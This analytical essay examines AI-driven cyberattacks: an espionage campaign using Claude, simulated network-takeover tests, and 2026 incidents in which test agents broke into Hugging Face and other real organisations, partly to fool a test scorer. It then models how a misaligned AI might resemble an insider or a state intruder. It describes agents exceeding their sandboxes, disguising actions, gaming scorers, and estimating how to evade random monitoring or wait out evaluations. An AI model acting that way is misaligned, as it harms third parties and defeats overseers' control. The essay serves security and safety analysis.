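AI models can now do much of the work that made targeted attacks expensive. The evidence comes from a human-directed espionage campaign, trials on simulated networks, and several break-ins in 2026 that nobody had ordered.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its AI model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

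People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or deciding which data to take. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. It surveyed networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept records that let an operator resume an intrusion days later without reconstructing the earlier work.

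Claude often overstated its findings, though, and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The account warrants some caution because Anthropic is its only source. The company names none of the victims, doesn't explain how it identified the sponsor, and publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own records. It inferred the 80–90% figure from the volume and timing of requests, and the figure covers tactical work, not choosing targets or building the attackers' software. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that security teams should use more AI.

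Unlike breach statistics, the case shows how many organisations an attacker chose and failed to enter. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one target in six. This is only a rough success rate, because Anthropic closed the group's accounts over ten days and can't know what the group did with other tools. Some of the remaining 25 may have had good defences, and the group may have run out of time to breach others.

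Broader surveys found a smaller effect that year. Mandiant judged that the breaches of 2025 were not the direct result of AI, and Verizon found that AI-assisted malware mostly repeated known techniques. Neither finding contradicts Anthropic's account. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and put its own programming effort into connecting them to Claude, so a count of new techniques would have missed it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar point about a later case, in which the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar.

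### What cheap labour does to the cost per target

Anthropic gives two examples of how the group divided work between Claude and people. Finding a flaw and using it to break in took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to 20 minutes of a person's. Together, the two tasks took 3 to 10 hours of Claude's time and 7 to 30 minutes of human time, or about 4–5% as much. If a person would otherwise have needed as long as Claude did, human labour per target fell at least 20-fold. Anthropic's estimate that people did 10–20% of the work across the whole campaign implies a smaller fall of five- to tenfold.

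A fall of that size would change which victims a criminal can afford to attack. Suppose a successful break-in earns a gang $40,000 on average and each attempt costs $10,000 in skilled labour. The gang needs one attempt in four to succeed to break even. If an attempt costs $500, one in 80 is enough, so the gang can try organisations it would have passed over and be much less careful in guessing which ones will pay.

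Even with a 20-fold cut in labour and free computing, targeted attacks would reach far fewer people than spam for the same money. For the price of 350 million emails, Herley's hour-per-victim attacker could reach about 7,700 people instead of 386, or one for every 45,000 emails. The first organisations affected would probably be mid-sized ones, too small to justify weeks of a skilled team's time but able to pay a ransom.

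The remaining minutes of human work matter because their total grows with the number of targets. As long as models report false successes, somebody has to check their results. Herley's scammers have the same problem with people who reply but never pay. If models became reliable enough to work unchecked, the cost per target would fall to the price of computing, and an attack written for one victim could become scalable in Herley's sense.

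When each attempt takes less effort, an intelligence service can also attack lower-priority targets. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a report after an AI-driven intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that such tools make it easier to run a campaign that is both broad and patient. Human attackers have mostly had to choose between the two. The catalogue entry for a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 lists 37 more group designations like GTG-1002, though a designation doesn't show that a group broke into anything.

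### A simulated network takeover

It is rarely clear how often attackers fail in real campaigns, but researchers can repeat the same attack in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. It built the network because its shorter tests measure skills in isolation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions of those tests, which no model could complete before April 2025.

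Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs, and a newer version did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated networks. Ten runs each are too few to show how much it had improved. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly between them about 37% of the time. The Decoder also reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had saturated the Institute's tests, so the tests no longer distinguish well between the strongest models.

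Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its completed runs from three in ten to six in ten. A model can therefore look harmless on long attacks until shortly before it starts to complete them.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The Institute told the model to attack and gave it access to networks that it describes as vulnerable, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. The researchers couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

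The number of completed runs also doesn't measure how often a defender would detect the attack. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack, only 19% of 32-step attacks would escape notice, and the newer version's success rate would fall from six in ten to about one in nine. With a 0.5% chance per step, the newer version would still succeed about half the time. As in Lohn's models, the result depends heavily on the detection rate.

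### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and says the models were running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

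Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

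In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The agents' written reasoning suggests a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

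A victim normally has only the traces an attacker leaves, and here a competent victim drew a reasonable conclusion that seems to have been at best half right. The investigators had much better evidence, but it was also imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that the agents had disguised, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about such tampering always concerned tricking the scorer, not people.

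The agents persisted with tasks that a person might have abandoned. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the research model's training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during training, so the persistence may have come partly from what OpenAI had rewarded.

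The agents also shared what they learned, which Lohn's model assumes attackers won't do. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped their other work and joined in. But some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

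The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They obtained administrator rights over several groups of servers and could have changed some of Hugging Face's code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company's own assessment confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions and found no unauthorised changes to its code or published software. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

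### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine alerts. The recorded activity began early on 9 July and ended on the afternoon of 13 July, when the security team cut off network access. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had put them together in time. About 44% of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

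OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw them using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage in a shared software service. Security staff began investigating the next day and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board, but the people in charge didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another. A reset of the kind FlipIt recommends achieves little if the intruder can return the same day.

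Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. The investigation led to Hugging Face on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. These signs were all inside one company, unlike the SolarWinds warnings, which had been scattered across different organisations.

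Hugging Face, which was defending against the attack, also used AI, and reconstructed what had happened in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. This gives some support both to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that defenders will benefit from AI and to the objection that defenders face restrictions their opponents can ignore.

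### Three breaches in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a real organisation. Claude had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open.

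The most serious case involved four runs by Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

A newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained passwords from this company, which it had not known existed, and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early on, it had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet it was using were real, but it then persuaded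 itself that the internet was not real.

In the third case, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude was pursuing the assigned task under a false belief about where it was. This explanation fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Anthropic itself thinks the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. The newest model behaved best, but there was only one incident per model, so this could easily be chance.

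### Comparing the incidents with human attacks

The table treats the agents' activity inside OpenAI as a separate incident, since it began almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Victim | Choice of target | Concealment | Duration | Time to detection | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Whatever was within reach | Some, aimed at the test's scorer | About ten weeks | First signs after two weeks, full picture after ten | OpenAI |
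| Hugging Face | Chosen for what it might hold | Encoded traffic | Four and a half days | Within four and a half days | Hugging Face |
| Company with the same name as a fictional one | Mistaken identity | None reported | Not published | Not published | Anthropic |
| Security company | Opportunistic | Malware posing as an ordinary package | Package online for about an hour | An hour for the package, not published for the break-in | PyPI, then Anthropic |
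| Company found by scanning | Opportunistic | None reported | Part of one run | Not published | Anthropic |

Anthropic found all three of its incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. It means little that this is close to the median of 122 days for human spies, or that Hugging Face's four and a half days are well below the overall median of 14. A spy still has access to the network on day 122, whereas Claude had access only during short test runs, and nobody had looked at the records since.

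Days are also a poor unit for comparing AI agents with people, because agents can do much more in a day. A person performing one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to carry out the 17,600 actions recorded in the Hugging Face attack. A defender who took four and a half days to respond therefore gave the agents time to do what would take a human intruder about seven weeks. This is the effect of relative speed in Lohn's model.

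The victims did less well than the table suggests. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed theirs. Both were breached with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic could find the breaches because it had kept a transcript of everything its models did, and the search took two days. Nobody has such a transcript for a human intruder, or for a model that a criminal runs on private hardware.

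Five incidents at two companies are a tiny, unrepresentative sample. All happened in training or testing, most during exercises in which a model's task was to break into something. They became public because a victim spoke up or a developer searched its own files. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Many others may be in records that nobody has reviewed.

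### Crime, espionage or neither

In these break-ins, the agents took passwords and data, as a criminal or a spy would, but only to get a better test score. Nobody made money from the break-ins, and no government learned anything from them. At Hugging Face, the agents had far more access than they used. A ransomware gang with that access would have locked the servers, and an intelligence service would probably have tried to keep it for a year.

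The agents' persistence fits neither type, because they kept to the task but treated victims as interchangeable. Before turning to Hugging Face, they broke into an application on Modal, another AI platform, and found nothing useful. Claude's research model went through thousands of addresses when it couldn't reach its assigned target. The nearest human parallel is the group that broke into RSA to get at defence contractors, because it also changed victims while keeping the same goal.

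The research model stopped when it discovered that the target was real, which no criminal or spy would have done. Many of the agents at Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their instructions, but they took part because they thought it would help the other agents. OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another gave the order and set a six-minute deadline.

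OpenAI was paying for the computing, so the agents did not need to make a profit, but they did have a budget. Many of the runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the agents had found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer.

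## Which attacker a misaligned AI would resemble

The agents behind the break-ins of 2026 started out inside their developers' own systems, so a misaligned AI might resemble a human insider as well as a bulk criminal or a state intruder. The comparison is clearer one property at a time, because a single AI system could have an insider's access and a state intruder's patience and still make the same mistake in every copy.

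### Eight properties compared

| Property | Bulk criminal | State intruder | Human insider | Closest match for a misaligned AI | Depends on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on effort | Must make a profit | Budget and staff | Own time, fear of being caught | State intruder | Little |
| Patience | Low | High | Varies | State intruder, if it has long-term aims | Yes |
| Knowledge of the defender | Slight | Gained by study | Gained at work | Insider | Partly |
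| Access at the start | None | None | Legitimate | Insider | No |
| Independence of attempts | Low | High | High, since people differ | Bulk criminal | Yes |
| Failures visible and usable for training | Many | Few | Few | Bulk criminal | Yes |
| Resources and safe haven | Moderate, sometimes a haven | Large, with a government's protection | The employer's, no haven | Insider | Yes |
| Cost of a single success | Usually small | Large | As large as the access allows | Insider | Yes |

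A misaligned AI wouldn't have to earn money, so Herley's profit constraint wouldn't limit it. Somebody else would pay for its computing, much as a government pays for an intelligence officer's work. Unlike a government, which wants the operation to continue, the AI's operator would stop paying if it found out what the AI was doing.

An attacker can be patient only if its aim lasts longer than one task. The attack on Hugging Face faded partly because the agents' runs ended. A system that kept an aim from one task to the next could wait.

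An outside attacker has to find out how the victim works, while an AI agent reads the company's files and uses its software as part of its job. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) adds that a model's training data may include every known case of a human insider. A weak system might make little use of that knowledge, but it would still have an insider's access, because the company gives it passwords and permissions.

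All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, like copies of a worm. But output varies somewhat from run to run, copies get different tasks, and at Hugging Face hundreds of agents built on one another's discoveries. A more capable system could also vary its attempts on purpose.

An operator can use an agent's recorded failures as training examples, but only if somebody reads the records. An agent that could disguise its actions would also leave less evidence in them.

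A government hacker who fails can try again from a country that won't extradite them. An AI agent runs on servers that its operator can switch off, so it lacks that protection unless it copies itself to other machines. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists self-replication among the behaviours that researchers have already seen in experiments.

A successful spam message usually costs one person some money, but a successful attack by a misaligned agent could do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow. A capable agent might also gain more permissions. In one of Martin and Mercer's examples, the agent persuades a manager that it can't do its work without more access.

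Counting the properties a misaligned AI shares with each kind of attacker doesn't settle which one it would resemble, because the properties affect one another. For example, the fact that copies of an AI fail in the same way hardly helps defenders if nobody can see the failures. Writers on the subject differ mainly over which property they treat as decisive.

### The case for the bulk attacker

If copies of a model fail in the same way, developers may be even better placed than the makers of spam filters. This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author sets it out in full. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the general precedent of filters, but their argument relies on defences outside the model.

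A developer can test a model as often as it likes and inspect its internals. If a flaw shows up in one task out of 10,000, a test of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. The developer can then retrain the model, which changes every copy, whereas a mail provider can't retrain spammers.

Parts of the argument appear in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a 2023 post about AI risk, and in the online discussion of it. One participant in the discussion proposed recording whatever surprised any deployed copy of a system. The developers would use the combined record to improve a simulator and retrain the system there, so that no copy had to learn on its own in the real world. According to the post, ChatGPT became much harder to trick into breaking its rules after OpenAI trained it on tricks that had worked. Filters improve the same way, although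 ChatGPT's attackers were human users and the post gives no figures.

The strongest reply is that a test predicts behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it can recognise a test, 30,000 clean results are no evidence of what it will do afterwards. Retraining may also fail. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to start misbehaving on a certain date, and further training didn't remove all the deception. The researchers produced this behaviour deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

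Uniformity can also make misalignment harder to catch. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The company should expect about ten disloyal employees and 990 colleagues who might report them. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being misaligned, there is a 99% chance that no copy is misaligned and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number is still ten, but in the bad case there is no aligned copy to report the others. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different suppliers to check one another, as human colleagues do.

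Automated checks also have weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even game-playing systems far better than any human have lost to opponents who searched for their blind spots. It warns that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance. A detector that catches 99% of typical misbehaviour could therefore still miss most misbehaviour by a system that is trying to evade it.

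A professional security tester describes a similar problem in *Security Mindset*, an essay on what 20 years of software failures might teach AI researchers. Every year the tester reported the same flaw to one organisation, which kept blocking the latest example instead of fixing the cause. The tester still recommends keeping lists of known examples, since the software industry needed many of them before it understood the right fix, but doubts that AI researchers will get as many real examples of each kind of failure. The case that a misaligned AI would resemble a bulk attacker is therefore strongest for failures that show up in ordinary use and do limited damage.

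### The case for the state intruder

*Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, an essay from a 2023 research fellowship, uses state-linked hacking groups as its model for attacks by advanced AI. It estimates that an attack on a government department or on critical infrastructure takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled work. For SolarWinds it assumes 200 people working full-time for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours.

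The essay then asks how long an AI system would need for the same work. If *W* is the number of human hours required, the time is

*T* = *W* / (*N* × *V* × *F*)

where *N* is the number of copies, *V* their speed relative to a person, and *F* the share of their actions that serve the hidden purpose. A system under close supervision has to keep *F* low to avoid notice. The first row of the table uses the essay's assumptions for a system in training, and the second is its example of a feasible attack. The third applies the formula to a system that has copied itself to servers nobody is watching.

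| Situation | Copies | Speed | Share of hidden actions | Time for 10,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 5 times human | 1 in 1,000 | 23 years |
| A feasible attack | 100 | 5 times human | 1 in 100 | 12 weeks |
| Outside supervision | 100 | 5 times human | All | 20 hours |

The inputs are guesses, as the essay acknowledges. One of its examples also leaves out *F*, giving four days for ten copies working at ten times human speed with one action in 100 hidden. With *F* included, they would need about 14 months.

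Under the formula, a system with long-term aims has a reason to wait. Developers supervise a model closely during training and evaluation, and later give it more copies, more tools and more freedom. The essay concludes that a system aware of its situation would do best to wait until the evaluations were over. Such a system also wouldn't need to make a profit, so it could behave well for as long as necessary. Together, these points make the full case that a misaligned AI would resemble a state intruder, though this case is also a reconstruction.

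One objection is that a model loses more by waiting than a government does, because its developer may replace it. If a company replaces its model once a year on average, at unpredictable times, a model that waits six months has about a 61% chance of still being in use. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about two-thirds, for example from 30% to 50%. In Allodi's terms, the model has a high δ even if it is otherwise patient. A system that expected its successor to share its aims would lose less by waiting, but it is unknown whether any system would reason this way.

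A misaligned AI may also have fewer chances to try again. Sandworm could return to Ukraine's grid after a failure, but a developer that catches a misaligned model can shut down every copy at once. The model could try again only if it had already copied itself elsewhere, or if retraining left its aim in place and taught it to hide that aim better. State intruders are therefore a better guide to how a misaligned AI might behave before discovery than to what would happen afterwards.

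### The case for the insider

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Martin used to head the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. They compare human and AI insiders on several characteristics.

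- **Intent.** An insider may do harm deliberately or by accident. For an AI, intent could come from its design, its instructions or a goal that nobody gave it.
- **Outside influence.** A foreign service can recruit an employee, and an attacker can manipulate a model.
- **Covertness.** The best human insiders may never come to light, so organisations underestimate how many they have.
- **Timing.** Most known insiders turn against their employer after joining. A model could arrive with a harmful tendency, or develop one as its data and instructions change.
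- **Access.** Employees tend to accumulate permissions over the years, and AI agents could do the same.

The comparison suggests defences that someone worried only about intruders might miss, such as vetting a system before trusting it and monitoring it afterwards. It also does not require assuming that a model wants to do harm.

It is less clear whether an AI insider would be harder to catch than a human one. Martin and Mercer wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* in January 2025 that AI insiders "will be harder to find than their human counterparts". Their longer paper says only that an AI "might be even harder to detect", since it works faster, takes in more information and is strange to us. It also says that software can run many tests on a model very quickly, which is a reason to expect AI insiders to be easier to catch. Martin and Mercer have no measurements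 to support either view. They also concede that their examples of AI insiders, most of which come from experiments, don't require any intention to deceive.

Pistillo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. Most of them work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. They reduce insider risk to authorised access and actions that cause damage, whether intended or not. AI models now have authorised access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about what they had done.

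Comparing a misaligned AI to a malicious insider is reasonable when describing the kinds of harm that can result. Most of the US rules on insider risk refer to "a person", so a programme that follows them literally could overlook an AI agent with the same permissions as an employee. The comparison goes too far when applied to defence, because defenders can make a thousand copies of an AI, replay the same morning with small changes, and read a full record of everything it did, which no employer can do with an employee. One hidden flaw could also make every copy of an AI disloyal on the same day, a risk that employers don't face with a human workforce.

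Other parts of the comparison don't transfer well. Vetting relies on criminal records, debts and past jobs, none of which a model has. Martin and Mercer suggest published test results as a rough substitute for a CV, though a model that recognised the tests could mislead an employer more thoroughly than a padded CV does. They discuss deterring outsiders who might tamper with a model, but don't suggest that the threat of punishment would deter the model itself. They also say that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, so even a perfect analogy would lead to many methods that haven't been properly tested.

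### Whether training has an attacker

The comparisons so far assume that a misaligned AI already exists. In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that no attacker model fits the earlier stage, when developers are trying to give a system good values. Pope is criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe and wants developers to think the way computer security experts do.

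Pope's main argument is that attackers adapt to defenses and AI training doesn't. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, but a training method that produces acceptable values 99% of the time will go on doing so. Training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score and doesn't look for ways around the developer's methods. Pope adds that developers could train several models and have them check one another. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, both would go wrong only once in 10,000 times, but models trained on similar data by similar methods might well fail together.

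He accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he claims that this future possibility doesn't make today's training an adversarial problem. He also points out that security researchers usually know when they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what a result means.

Matthew Gray replied in the discussion that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system is "thinking back". If a training method works only because the model isn't thinking about it, the method may fail once the model does. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back, and that a security mindset becomes appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. Gray agreed with both points but disagreed with Pope about how many combinations of training data and objectives would produce an aligned system. Gray thinks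 most would not, so developers need the security mindset when choosing among them.

Yudkowsky's own account of that mindset requires more than a habit of imagining attacks. His 2017 dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, calls that habit "ordinary paranoia" and warns that people who have it may overestimate their safety. A later essay summarising his view, also called *Security Mindset*, explains that developers could go on finding and patching flaws forever, so they need a positive argument that the system is secure. In the companion dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one character advises anyone building something new and complex that must withstand adversarial pressure to plan for the first attempt to fail.

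Arbital's *AI safety mindset* comes close to a compromise. It agrees that an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". To make everything go right, developers have to look for unexpected ways the system could score well, much as a security tester looks for unexpected ways to break in.

Training can also exploit a weakness without anyone intending it to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that the "adversary" may be a fairly simple optimisation process such as gradient descent. When one AI system scores another's answers, training favours high-scoring answers, including those that exploit the scorer's mistakes. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced complex cheating in its research model is consistent with this. Such training resembles what Lohn calls learning attempts, because it keeps each change that improved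 the score.

Pope is right that nobody is planning against the developer during training, but training can still steadily push a model toward exploiting a flawed test. Developers can stop the process, look at what it has rewarded and start again, because it doesn't delay or hide its effects as a spy would. That advantage shrinks if training produces a model that behaves well only when someone is watching.

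The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that misalignment can arise in training with no adversary involved, and may get worse as systems become more capable. It adds that a misaligned model and one an attacker has tampered with may behave alike, and that many of the same tools detect both. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo similarly argues that attacks by people who use AI to do harm would, except at the very beginning, look much the same as those of a misaligned AI. If so, Pope's objection applies to how the attacker arises, and the three attacker models remain useful for understanding what it does afterwards.

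### A thousand copies in one company

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent to write software and manage accounts. Training has unintentionally given the model the aim of controlling more computing power than its tasks require. Each copy works five times as fast as a person, and one in 100 of its actions serves this hidden aim.

If one action equals a minute of human work, the copies take 300,000 actions an hour. The company checks 30 of them each hour, chosen at random. At ten minutes per check, this occupies five reviewers around the clock. One recognised case is enough for the company to stop every copy.

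A misaligned AI would need to do different amounts of hidden work depending on which of the three attackers it resembled. One that resembles a bulk criminal keeps repeating the same crude shortcut. One that resembles a state intruder has to complete the 10,000-hour operation described in the fellowship essay. An insider already has most of the access it needs, so the assumed requirement in the table is 100 hours of work.

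| Model | Hidden work | Time taken | Chance of going unnoticed if reviewers recognise half of what they see | Chance if they recognise 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk criminal, first day | 1,200 hours | 24 hours | 3% | 93% |
| State intruder | 10,000 hours | 8 days | Almost none | 55% |
| Insider | 100 hours | 2 hours | 74% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact size. A long operation gives reviewers many chances to catch it, so it succeeds only if the hidden work looks routine. The insider can succeed even against good reviewers because it needs to do so little. A company that gives its agents broad permissions therefore lets a misaligned system skip most of the work that might have exposed it.

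Slowing down wouldn't help the system against these reviewers. If it hid only one action in 1,000, the large operation would take 12 weeks instead of eight days, but it would involve the same number of hidden actions, so the expected number of detections would stay the same. Slowing down does help against alarms triggered by sudden bursts of activity, which is one reason to use random checks as well.

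What the company can learn from a failure also depends on which attacker the AI resembles. With a bulk attacker, one recognised shortcut helps the developer find thousands of similar ones in the records, which it can use to retrain the model and test whether the shortcut is gone. With a state intruder, the company may find one suspicious action among many that look normal, and retraining against that action could remove the aim or only the visible sign of it. With an insider, there may be no earlier failure to learn from, because the harmful act could be the first use of a permission the agent had held for months. The company would at least have a complete record to study afterwards, if the agent couldn't alter it.

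Failing to catch a harmful act does the least damage under the bulk model. One copy gets some computing power it shouldn't have, and the company can fix the problem the following week, as Böhme and Moore's defender does. Under the state model, a missed act could end with the system running on outside servers, where the company can't monitor it or switch it off. Under the insider model, the damage depends on how the company divides permissions. If each copy can reach only one customer's account, one harmful act affects one customer. But because the copies share the same flaw, all 1,000 might act in the same hour, and narrow permissions for each copy would then protect much less than they would with 1,000 different employees.

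### Today's agents and systems that plan around their overseers

Today's agents seem to combine an insider's access with failures that are still fairly visible. Those that attacked Hugging Face, for example, left written reasoning that explained their goals. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have behaved well for months while waiting for an opportunity, although an agent that did so undetected wouldn't appear in the record.

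CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many of the most worrying examples of misaligned behaviour come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a model conflicting instructions or a chance to evade oversight. Pistillo and colleagues say that behaviour in such experiments doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary use. The experiments show what models can do under pressure, which is a reason to monitor them, but they don't measure how often deployed agents turn against their operators.

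A misaligned AI that planned around its overseers could behave well in tests, vary what its copies tried and make harmful actions look routine. Defenders would then lose the steady supply of recognisable failures that now helps them, and the AI would resemble a bulk attacker much less. It would still have an insider's access, but its patience and concealment would be closer to those of a state intruder. The nearest human equivalent would be a spy whom a foreign service has placed on the staff, which is also Martin and Mercer's example of a covert insider.

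Even a spy on the staff would be an incomplete match for a misaligned AI. A spy has one body and a government to return to, while the AI would have many copies and might lose all of them through one mistake. It would probably have to succeed or escape before its operator recognised what it was doing.

The change from one kind of system to the other could be hard to see. If a model fails fewer tests after retraining, its developer can't tell from that result alone whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the tests. Records from ordinary use are better evidence, particularly from situations where the model had no reason to expect a check. But if the model assumes that somebody is always checking, the developer can't use those records to distinguish good values from caution either.
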